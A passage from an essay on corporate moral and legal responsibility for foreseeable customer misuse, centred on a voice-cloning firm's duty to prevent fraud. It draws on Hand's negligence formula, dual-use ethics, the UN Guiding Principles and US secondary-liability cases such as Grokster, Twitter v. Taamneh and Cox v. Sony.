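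Ware makes the point with another of Williams's cases, in which Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one himself. She takes the case to show that Jim must refuse, but Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. George is a better model for a supplier, because nobody will die right away if he refuses.

Critics reply that integrity can be a kind of self-indulgence. If George's refusal means the weapons are developed sooner, future victims might wish he had worried less about his principles. This is a serious objection to Williams, but most companies can't use it, because the argument for taking the job depends on George doing it less harmfully than his replacement would. A voice-cloning firm could argue that customers are better off with it than with a careless rival if it had a strict consent check, but not if it had no check at all.

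The claim that blocked thieves would just switch to a competitor is often wrong too. Suppose the firm installs a check that stops all 40 thieves from using its software. If 30 of them switch to a competitor and the other ten give up, victims keep the $500,000 a year those ten would have stolen. Jonathan Glover warned in 1975 against dismissing small differences like this. He imagined 100 bandits who each used to steal one villager's bowl of 100 beans, but now each take one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry.

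The excuse that someone else would have done the same harm fails even when it is true. Honoré describes two huntsmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each huntsman can say that he made no difference, but both are plainly responsible. Consumer Reports found four voice-cloning companies that lacked basic safeguards. If the excuse were good, each could point to the other three, and nobody would be to blame for a practice that all four could stop.

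### "The blame belongs to the wrongdoer"

According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, first-year law students usually start with the same view as most people, that the mugger should be held responsible and not someone who was merely negligent. This is partly right, because the mugger deserves the most blame, and a company that talked about shared responsibility to excuse him would insult his victims.

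Blaming the company doesn't reduce the thief's blame, though people often assume it does. Compensation is divided between them because the victim shouldn't collect the same money twice. If a court holds the thief 80% responsible for a $50,000 loss and the firm 20%, they owe $40,000 and $10,000. Blame has no fixed total to divide. When a woman hires a man to kill her husband, her guilt doesn't make the killer half as guilty as he would have been if he had acted alone. If it did, each member of a large enough gang would be almost innocent of a murder they committed together. Michael Zimmerman argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome.

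Each person's blame depends on what that person did, knew and could have done. The thief is to blame for stealing. The managers are to blame for leaving out a check that would have stopped him, and his character doesn't change how careless they were. His conduct does matter if it changes what they could reasonably have done. If he uses forgery to get past a good consent check, they deserve less blame or none because they took care, not because he is guilty.

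### Responsibility without ordinary blame

Some philosophers think blame is the wrong approach to harms with many contributors. In "Faultless Responsibility" (2016), Luciano Floridi considers outcomes that arise from many small, morally neutral actions, which he calls *distributed moral actions*. For example, a network of traders, programs and websites might together ruin a small business, although nobody in it did anything wrong. Floridi would by default hold everyone whose action helped cause the outcome fully responsible, whatever they intended, although they could overturn the default. He borrows the idea partly from strict liability, and aims to give everyone in the network a reason to improve it.

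One objection is that this assigns responsibility without fault. A firm with the best consent checks in the industry and a firm with none would start out equally responsible, because both firms' software contributed to a theft. The victim's bank and telephone company might be responsible too. If we call all of them responsible in the same sense, we lose the distinction a victim most wants to draw, between those who wronged her and those who were merely involved. Floridi can answer that he is only allocating a duty to put things right. That is a reasonable way to decide who should pay for better safeguards, but not whom to blame. His theory also fits misuse badly, since the theft is wrong in itself and one person plainly commits it.

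Trystan Goetze's "Mind the Gap" (2022) makes the more modest claim that software developers' close connection to a harm can make it right for them to take responsibility for it without being at fault. Goetze calls this connection *moral entanglement* and compares developers with parents whose child does something terrible, or with citizens ashamed of their country. They may not be to blame, but they are too closely connected to what happened to dismiss it. Bernard Williams had noticed something similar in a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels.

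Goetze's idea of moral entanglement fits a firm that takes reasonable care but still fails to stop a few thieves. Its managers have done nothing wrong, but they should still treat a victim's letter as their concern. They could explain what happened, help the police trace the account and perhaps refund the loss. A firm that never installed any checks, however, would be evading blame if it only expressed sorrow. Grodzinsky and colleagues welcome Goetze's idea but insist that developers must first try to anticipate harms and reduce the risks. If developers haven't done that, their responsibility is more direct. Someone who writes a program for taking control of strangers' pacemakers can't claim to be merely entangled in the deaths when another person uses it to kill.

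## How much must a company do about misuse it can foresee?

Anyone who sells kitchen knives knows that a customer will eventually stab somebody, but the foreseeability standard blames the seller only for failing to take reasonable care. Two people who accept the standard can still disagree about what care is reasonable, and so about what a particular firm has to do.

### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Other boats could have pumped her out, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the man employed to look after her had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the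 American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the fault. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if he omits a precaution when

B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand thought the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. The tug's crew had mishandled the ropes, but that did not excuse the owner.

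For the voice-cloning firm, the expected loss is 40 thefts of $50,000, or $2 million a year. No check will stop every theft, so we compare its cost with the part of the loss it would prevent. Suppose an identity check costs $600,000 a year, which means it breaks even if it stops 30% of the thefts. If it stops 60%, it saves victims $1.2 million, and the firm must install it. If it stops only 20%, it saves them $400,000, and the firm may leave it out.

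Each precaution also has to be judged by what it adds to the others, so a critic who faults a firm for omitting one has to ask how much more harm it would have prevented. With the better check installed, thieves still take $800,000 a year. A team that reviews suspicious accounts might cost $500,000 and catch half the remaining thieves, which saves $400,000, so the firm does not need it. If the firm had no identity check, the same team would save $1 million and be well worth the cost.

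The burden includes the trouble a check causes honest customers. If the check takes each of the 2 million customers two minutes a year, and we value their time at $15 an hour, they lose $1 million. The total burden is then $1.6 million, and even the better check fails the test. If it takes 30 seconds, the customers lose only $250,000 and the check passes easily. The firm could reduce the burden further by checking only customers who upload a new voice, so when managers complain that a precaution would be too much trouble, they may just have designed it badly.

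### What the arithmetic leaves out

The California mother who wired $5,400 to Mexico also spent five hours believing that kidnappers had her daughter. The formula works with any price we put on those hours, but it doesn't help us choose one. People find it even harder to accept a price on death. In a 1973 memo, analysts at Ford estimated the costs and benefits of a change to fuel systems that would reduce fires when cars rolled over. Using the regulator's figure of about $200,000 per death, they estimated the benefits at $49.5 million and the costs at $137 million. The memo became notorious, although the regulator used the same reasoning.

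Even putting a figure on the harm from a theft involves a moral judgement. When a thief takes $50,000, people applying the formula count the victim's loss but not the thief's equal gain, because the thief has no right to the money. If they counted both, the two would cancel out.

Another objection is that the people who save money are not the ones who lose it. If the firm leaves out the 20% check, eight more victims a year lose $50,000 each so that 2 million customers can save 30 cents each. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians add up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. The firm is risking the savings of people who may never have heard of it, unlike someone who skips a medical check-up to save money and risks his own health.

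In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon instead compares complaints one person at a time. A victim's complaint about losing $50,000 is stronger than a customer's complaint about paying 30 cents, so the firm should install even the 20% check. But this depends on when we compare the complaints. If the 40 thefts could happen to anyone in the United States, each person's chance of being robbed is about 1 in 8 million a year, and the 20% check is worth roughly a tenth of a cent to them. So before the thefts happen, nobody outside the firm has a complaint worth 30 cents. Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about whether to compare complaints before or after the harm occurs. A firm that refunded the victims would avoid much of the problem, since its customers would then bear the cost of the risk.

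The managers may also have no idea how likely misuse is, particularly before launch. They can sometimes get around this by working out how common misuse would have to be to justify a precaution. The $600,000 check that stops 60% of frauds pays for itself if thieves would otherwise take more than $1 million a year, which means 20 thefts, or one customer in 100,000. The managers then need to judge only whether the true rate is likely to be higher than that, and they might be able to do so from experience with rival products. This method is much less help with rare disasters. If sensible people put the chance anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a million, whoever chooses the number can get the answer they want from the formula. After a disaster, hindsight bias will lead people to choose a number near the high end.

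### Expected value and the limits on it

Hand's formula is based on the assumption that the company will sell the product, so a firm could adopt every precaution that passes the test and still do more harm than good. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas considers a procedure that compares all the options, including not going ahead.

In his example, a scientist is deciding whether to study how a flu virus could spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. The expected result is 2,500 lives saved and 5,000 lost, so she should not do it unless the chance of an attack is below 2.5%. In real life somebody else might make the same discovery, so she would have to compare the risks of going ahead with the risks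 that exist anyway.

Douglas discusses six objections to the procedure. Two also apply to Hand's formula, because we have no common measure for every kind of good and harm, and we often don't know the probabilities. He suggests treating the result as an imperfect guide. Two others are that people's estimates are biased and that the calculations take a lot of effort. In response, he suggests that scientists could follow simple rules and leave the calculations to a committee of experts, as long as the rules tend to produce the choices with the highest expected value.

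The last two objections are more fundamental, because they suggest that the option with the highest expected value may be the wrong one. Suppose that publishing a discovery has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and, independently, a 50% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is zero, the same as not publishing, but a cautious person would prefer not to take the risk. Perhaps the harm should also count for less if the scientist doesn't intend it, or if it happens only because someone else later does wrong.

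Douglas shows how one could include this in the calculation by giving such harms a lower weight. If the voice-cloning firm counted losses at half their value because thieves cause them, the 60% check would prevent $600,000 of weighted harm, exactly what it costs. With any larger discount, the firm could leave the check out. But the check is meant to stop thieves, so the discount makes little sense here. Douglas claims that expected value is a sensible default and that anyone who departs from it should explain why, but he doesn't decide whether the six objections succeed.

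John Forge's chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's collection starts instead from common morality, which he takes to let people do what they like as long as they don't harm others. Research is not exempt. On this view, scientists must not do a project that risks harm and offers no benefit. If it does offer benefits, they must still work to minimize the harm, even if that means sharing the results only with trusted colleagues. Forge admits that people may not welcome such strict controls. A duty to minimize harm is hard for a company to apply, because it can always add another check, and too many checks will drive honest customers away.

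*Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case, suggests a more workable limit. A batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman standing in the road. Balls had been hit out of the ground about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that this risk was too small to make the club negligent. But Lord Reid added that the difficulty of taking precautions should not count in the club's favour. He thought that a club that can't play without creating a substantial risk to people outside shouldn't play there at all.

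Lord Reid's rule can set the maximum risk that a company may impose on outsiders, however useful its product is, and the company can use Hand's formula to decide what to do about smaller risks. The voice-cloning firm's risk is probably below the maximum, because each person's chance of harm is tiny and the loss is money. A product that exposed people living nearby to a one-in-a-hundred chance of death each year would exceed the maximum, even if 2 million customers loved the product.

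### What raises or lowers the duty

The severity of a harm depends on its size and on whether anyone can undo it. A firm can refund the victim of a theft and learn from the complaint. If a product could help someone kill thousands of people, the maker can't wait for complaints, so it has to do much more of its work to prevent misuse before release. Douglas mentions giving the worst outcomes extra weight if people tend to underestimate how likely those outcomes are.

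Control after the sale matters because it makes precautions easier. The voice-cloning firm can close an account in a few minutes, so it is more to blame than a car dealer would be if it lets a known criminal keep using its product.

Information about a particular user greatly changes the expected loss. The chance that a random customer is a thief is 1 in 50,000, which makes the expected loss from each customer about a dollar a year. Suppose a victim then sends in the account name of the man she says robbed her, and experience shows that half of such complaints are accurate. The expected loss from doing nothing is now $25,000, while having an employee investigate would cost perhaps $50. The firm still shouldn't close the account without investigating, because half of such complaints are about innocent people.

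Hand's formula has no term for profit, but profit affects what we should count as a burden. We should count only what a precaution costs a firm in honest business. Suppose an identity check would ruin a firm that gets a third of its income from thieves. Its managers might say that no reasonable standard could require that, but the income they would lose is a share of stolen money, and they had no claim to it. A firm that earns a lot from misuse also has a reason not to look for it, so outsiders should be slower to believe that it didn't notice.

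### "It has too many uses to police"

Companies often defend themselves by saying their product is a general-purpose technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to railways, electricity and telephone networks, whose American providers have significant or near-total protection from liability for misuse because these technologies have so many uses. It also acknowledges that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. An electricity company doesn't have to pay for crimes committed with its power, but it still has to follow many safety rules. The comparison is therefore a better argument for enforcing care through regulation instead of liability than for requiring less care.

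In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find it puzzling that a company can defend itself by saying its product has many uses, since the good uses don't make the harmful ones any less harmful. They argue that whether this defence is persuasive depends on six factors, which they apply to generative AI. American copyright law has a version of the defence in the Betamax rule, which protects sellers of copying equipment that has substantial lawful uses.

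The more general a product is, the more usefulness it loses when a company tries to prevent misuse. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) cites the computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the mistaken belief that we could build a computer that does everything except the bad things. A toaster can't be used to design a bioweapon because it does little besides make toast. Nobody can reliably stop a computer from ever being used to invade privacy or infringe copyright without destroying the flexibility that makes it useful.

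Reasonable care never required perfect safety, so this reply works only against someone who demands it. The identity check is worth installing even though it misses 40% of the frauds. Generality is a strong excuse when a precaution would block many good uses along with the bad one, but a weak excuse when the company could have dealt with one well-known misuse at little expense and without affecting other uses.

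Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, treat generality as one of five features that affect how responsible developers are for what others do with their code. They adapt Luciano Floridi's method of tracing responsibility back through a network of contributors. They argue that we should sometimes take the software as a given and stop at the people who used it ("Fixed History"), and sometimes continue back to its developers ("Chained History").

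| Feature | Points away from the developer | Points towards the developer | Voice-cloning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Part of an operating system | Many layers above the hardware | Many layers above |
| Risk | Predictable, like sorting a list | Learns after release, or has no guaranteed right answer | Risky |
| Sensitivity of the data | Numbers typed into a calculator | Private data about people | People's voices |
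| Control over, or knowledge of, users | Developer limits who gets it | Anyone can get it | Anyone can sign up |
| Purpose | General | Special | Special |

All five features point towards the voice-cloning firm bearing some responsibility, but in other cases the features conflict. The part of an operating system that moves data around in memory handles very sensitive information, but it treats all data alike and can't distinguish sensitive data from other data, so Wolf and colleagues would not usually trace misuse back to its developers. Facebook's tool for giving outside developers access to user data was fairly general, but they think Facebook's developers should be considered for a share of the responsibility for its misuse by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Wolf and colleagues offer no way to weigh the features against each other and say that the list is not a checklist.

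The entry on control depends on whether the developer uses that control, so it doesn't conflict with the voice-cloning case, where the firm's ability to close accounts seemed to *increase* its duty. One of their examples is a professor who writes hacking software to teach a class of security professionals. If she makes sure that only the class can get it, she has done much of what care requires. If she could have restricted it but posted it on an open website, she has much more to answer for. Another is a fictional company that sells a device for seeing through walls only to the police and the military, and then plans to sell a jamming device to anyone who wants one. The jammer makes people appear several metres from where they are, so bystanders could get shot.

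These features help us decide whether to look at the developers at all, but we still need something like Hand's formula to work out what the developers should have done.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* describe what companies owe to people harmed in connection with their business. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are not binding law, but many large companies have promised to follow them. The principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm.

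A company that *causes* a harm through its own activities must stop or prevent it, and help put it right. A company that *contributes* to a harm must stop contributing, use whatever leverage it has (its ability to change what the wrongdoer does) to reduce the harm that remains, and help put things right. If a harm is only directly *linked* to a company's products or services through a business relationship, the company must still use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, but it does not have to compensate the victims. A company with too little leverage should try to get more, and if it can't, it should consider ending the relationship.

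Most arguments about downstream misuse are over whether a company contributed to the harm or was merely linked to it. Ruggie wrote in 2017, in a dispute about banks, that there is a continuum between the two. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. On this view, a company can move from "linked" to "contributing" by doing nothing. For example, a voice-cloning firm with a good identity check is linked to the few thefts that get past it, but a firm that gets 40 complaints a year and changes nothing is probably contributing, and owes the victims some compensation.

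Under the Guiding Principles, a company's duty comes from its connection to the harm, and its leverage affects what it must do. Leverage alone does not create the duty. Ruggie rejected an earlier proposal to hold companies responsible for everything within their "sphere of influence" because it would make them answer for any harm they were powerful enough to affect.

The Guiding Principles also limit the kind of balancing that Hand's formula allows. A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can repair it. It can't make up for violating some people's rights by doing good elsewhere. A voice-cloning firm that gave free software to people who had lost their voices through illness would still owe the victims of fraud just as much.

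### Do we want companies to police their customers?

Every duty to prevent misuse gives a company a reason to watch its customers. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls this the "Reverse Spider-Man Principle": with great responsibility comes great power. If we hold a telephone company responsible for what its customers say, it will have to listen to their calls and decide who may have a telephone.

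Courts have sometimes refused to impose liability for this reason. In the early 1900s, American prosecutors wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected bookmakers, and one court replied that such companies were not "the censors of public or private morals". In *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), a man injured in a gang shootout at a mobile-home park argued that the landlord should not have rented to gang members. The California Supreme Court answered that such a duty would lead landlords to turn away anyone who looked like a possible gang member, including families with teenage sons from an ethnic group the landlords associated with gangs.

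Volokh thinks moral pressure can have the same effect as legal liability. Companies usually have good commercial reasons not to police their customers, because policing costs money, leads to embarrassing mistakes and drives people to competitors. But if the public expects every company to do it, customers can't avoid it by switching. Companies hire staff whose jobs depend on finding misuse, and those staff find more of it. Critics who get one group excluded then ask why another is still allowed. Volokh doesn't claim this settles the matter, but he wants us to weigh the loss of freedom whenever we ask a company to take more responsibility.

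The best reply to the objection that precautions invade privacy is to weigh that loss of privacy and prefer precautions that involve little or no monitoring. An identity check takes some privacy from honest customers. A consent check for voice cloning takes less, because the company only has to confirm that the person whose voice is being copied has agreed. It applies to every customer, so the company doesn't need to know anyone's politics or guess who looks like a criminal. Following up a victim's complaint means examining one account for a specific reason. Volokh accepts narrow checks with clear criteria, such as background checks on people who buy guns. His privacy argument is much stronger against a duty to read customers' messages or refuse service to people who seem suspicious.

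He also suggests that businesses should sometimes leave crime to the police. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examines a similar idea about scientists, that they may pursue knowledge and leave others to worry about misuse. He finds the division of labour the most promising argument for this idea, but concludes that it supports only a very weak version with little practical importance. In the voice-cloning case, the division of labour fails because the police can pursue a thief once he has stolen the money, but only the firm can change its software.

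This reply answers only part of Volokh's worry. As precautions get cheaper, reasonable care requires more of them. Until at least the late 1960s, American courts didn't expect employers to check job applicants' criminal records nationwide, because it cost too much. Now that the checks are cheap, an employer who skips them risks being found negligent, and people with old convictions struggle to find work. Suppose that AI could soon scan every recording that the voice-cloning firm's customers make, for $100,000 a year, and stop another $400,000 of theft. If only money counted, the firm would have to scan them all, even though 1,999,960 of its 2 million customers have done nothing wrong. To avoid that conclusion, we would have to give their privacy a high monetary value or treat it as something the firm may not trade away, just as Lord Reid would not let a cricket club trade away the safety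 of people in the road.

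## Why does the law sometimes require intent and sometimes only foreseeability?

A victim of the voice-cloning thefts who sued the firm in an American court could accuse it of helping the thief or of selling its software carelessly. To win on the first accusation, she would usually have to show that the firm meant to help, or at least took a culpable part in the theft. Showing that the firm knew some of its customers were thieves would not be enough. For the second accusation, she would argue only that the firm should have foreseen such thefts and did not take reasonable care to prevent them. The facts behind both accusations could be identical, so the difference may be moral or may come only from how her lawyer words the complaint.

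### What counts as helping

Secondary liability is legal liability for helping or encouraging another person's wrong, and its best-known form is aiding and abetting. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. According to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), the pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. It did so even though the Bureau of Narcotics had told it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Court held that the pharmacy could be convicted because it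 both knew about the doctor's business and joined in it.

In civil cases, courts often start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which held a woman liable for a killing committed during a break-in by a burglar she lived with and kept the books for. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* (Parr, 2024) explains that the case requires that someone commits a wrong, that the helper is generally aware of her role in something illegal, and that she knowingly gives substantial help. She may then also be liable for other wrongs that were a foreseeable result. In this branch of the law, foreseeability therefore matters only for people who have already knowingly helped with a wrong.

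The law can hold an accomplice responsible for a killing she took no direct part in, so judges have good reason to be strict about who counts as an accomplice.

### From the Betamax to Grokster

In 1976 the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some owners were copying their films from television, but they sought no remedy against the owners. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for its buyers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch once at a later time, which the Court considered lawful.

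Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reports that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Sandra Day O'Connor then changed her mind and Sony won.

The Betamax rule rests as much on other people's interests as on Sony's state of mind. The two studios together owned well under a tenth of television programming, and the main sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers were happy for viewers to record their programmes. Winning would have given the studios control over a machine that millions of honest people wanted. Sony also had no contact with its customers after the sale, unlike the voice-cloning firm, which can close an account.

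The defendants in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), Grokster and StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software and sold advertising. A statistician hired by the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The defendants disputed the figure but conceded that most downloads were infringing. Their software had no central server, so they did not know who was copying what, and the lower courts cleared them under the Betamax rule.

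The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It relied on three kinds of evidence that the companies wanted people to infringe. They courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service then losing a copyright case. Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files. Their advertising income also grew with use, most of which was illegal. StreamCast's chief technology officer had written that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because he wanted the publicity. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product to promote its use for infringement, and shows this purpose through words or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that follows.

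The Court treated the missing filter only as evidence of the companies' intent, and added that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself. A company with the same software and users might therefore have escaped liability if it had kept quiet about infringement in public and in its emails. Under the foreseeability standard, that company would also be to blame if it could have filtered the files at reasonable cost.

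### Standing back and watching

In 2017 a gunman from the Islamic State (ISIS) attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of a man who died there sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under an American statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit members and raise money, that the companies knew this, and that their algorithms had recommended ISIS videos.

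In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms, but did not think they had knowingly and substantially helped with the attack. According to Parr, the Court treated knowledge and help as a sliding scale: the less a company helps, the guiltier its state of mind must be for it to be liable. The companies had given very little help with this attack, and the relatives did not allege that the gunman had used their services. The relatives alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but did not say how much.

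The Court's reasoning about passive assistance has mattered more in later cases. Anyone could open an account, and ISIS received no special treatment. Telephone and email services are also open to anyone, and their providers are not usually liable for their customers' crimes. The algorithms matched every kind of content with whoever seemed likely to watch it. Once the algorithms were running, the Court reasoned, the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched". Failing to remove ISIS would have weighed more heavily against the companies if they had a separate legal duty to do so, but the relatives had not identified one.

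Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the ruling but wrote separately to caution that different allegations and records might lead to different conclusions, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. She also stressed that the decision interpreted one terrorism statute and that its general principles would not necessarily apply to other areas of law.

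Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* argues that the Court was wrong to call the companies passive. They maintain and update their platforms, which would eventually stop working otherwise. Their software keeps selecting what to show each user, so hosting a video is a continuing act that ends only when they take it down. The article also objects that if running the service is doing nothing, switching it off must be an act, so a company that cut off dissidents in a dictatorship would be actively helping the police catch them. It accepts that the companies may have deserved to win anyway, because they apparently knew nothing about the attack and their help had little connection with it.

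This criticism seems right. A company that chooses the order of everything its users see is not much like a bystander. But the fact that its algorithms treat terrorists and cooks alike still matters to the charge of aiding ISIS, because it is poor evidence that the company wants the terrorists to succeed. Equal treatment is no defence to a charge of carelessness, since a critic would object to the system recommending recruitment videos as readily as recipes.

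### Mexico's case against the gunmakers

The government of Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. According to Celis (2025), in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (Mexico)*, Mexico's basic theory was that the companies had not taken reasonable care to prevent trafficking, which is a complaint about foreseeable harm. But a 2005 statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, blocks most lawsuits against gunmakers over criminal misuse, including those based only on negligence. It makes an exception for a company that knowingly breaks a law on the sale of guns, so Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers.

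In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. Justice Elena Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico had not said which dealers were breaking the law or shown that the manufacturers knew which ones were. It also had not alleged that rogue dealers got better terms than honest ones. Mexico had plausibly alleged that the manufacturers could do more to find these dealers and cut off their supply, but Kagan considered this a failure to act, like the one in *Taamneh*.

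Her general rule is that a merchant that knows some customers will misuse its goods is not their accomplice unless it also promotes the crime. She wrote that failures to act, "even if in some sense blameworthy", rarely amount to aiding and abetting when there is no independent duty to act. The gunmakers therefore won, and, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, the Court did not need to consider whether they had been careless.

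### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about 6 million American subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal file-sharing and traces it to a particular internet connection. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of such file-sharing over about two years.

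Cox said it warned subscribers after a second notice. If more arrived, it cut off their access until they responded, and later until they called and listened to a warning. After 13 notices it could permanently close the account. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement during the period, while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Sony also pointed to employees who had complained about the notices and preferred to keep the subscribers' money. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement.

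A jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, nearly $100,000 per work. A federal appeals court rejected Sony's claim that Cox was *vicariously* liable. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could stop, and Cox charged a flat fee whatever its subscribers did. The court therefore set aside the award so that a jury could reconsider the amount. But it upheld the finding that Cox had *contributed* to the infringement by supplying internet access to people it knew would use it to infringe.

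On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding as well. Writing for seven justices, Clarence Thomas held that a provider is liable for contributing only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use, which was the test in the Betamax case. Internet access has lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged infringement. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable.

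Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to allowing only two ways to prove intent. She imagined a man who walks into an internet provider's shop and asks for a connection because a more scrupulous provider has cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sign him up without risking liability. She also thought the ruling made a 1998 statute pointless, because internet providers now have little need of the protection it offers. The statute shields them from copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers.

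Sotomayor would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a person's knowledge can sometimes prove intent. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can count as intending to help even if he would rather nobody got hurt. This is close to Sidgwick's definition of intention. But Sotomayor thought the knowledge had to be specific, and Cox knew only which connection an infringer had used. The infringer might be anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were themselves small internet providers with thousands of users.

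The difference between the two opinions would matter to the voice-cloning firm if courts applied them to fraud. Its managers can't identify future thieves, so they would probably avoid liability under either opinion. But suppose a victim reports a thief's account name, and the managers confirm that he is still stealing but keep him as a customer. Under Sotomayor's opinion, a court could infer that they intended to help him. They would not be liable under Thomas's rule as long as they had never encouraged theft and their software had substantial lawful uses.

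Sotomayor's point about identity is a better answer to the charge that Cox meant to help infringers than to a charge of carelessness, because Cox could suspend a connection without knowing who had used it. Its best defence against carelessness would be that cutting off a household also punishes people who did nothing wrong. Closing 32 accounts may have been about right if Cox's warnings really ended 98% of the infringement, but the comparison with unpaid bills looks much worse for Cox if many subscribers carried on after a dozen warnings. The Court did not have to decide how well the warnings worked.

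Ochoa notes that federal appeals courts had for more than 50 years held people liable if they knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the new rule to make it harder to sue online marketplaces and AI companies over what their users do. Midjourney, which runs an AI image generator, has already relied on the rule in a case brought by Disney and other studios. The studios reply that the rule does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court took the same approach to patents in *Hikma v. Amarin*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) explains that the patent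 owner must show that the defendant actively encouraged infringement.

### Carelessness and defective products

A company sued for its own carelessness gains little by saying it never intended its product to be used in a certain way. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a car's steering column into the driver's head. General Motors argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. A federal appeals court held that collisions are foreseeable, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design a car that protects people in a crash.

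American courts now often judge a product's design by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. This is similar to Learned Hand's formula. In many states a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone misused the product, but only if the misuse was unforeseeable. (If a product leaves the factory with a flaw, such as a cracked part, strict liability applies instead.)

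The same approach can cover deliberate crimes. In 1986 a woman in New York died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Tampering was foreseeable, because seven people had died in the same way in 1982. A federal judge nevertheless ruled for the manufacturer in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), because the company had since added several tamper-resistant seals and no package could keep out every determined poisoner. The ruling depended on the company's precautions, not its intentions.

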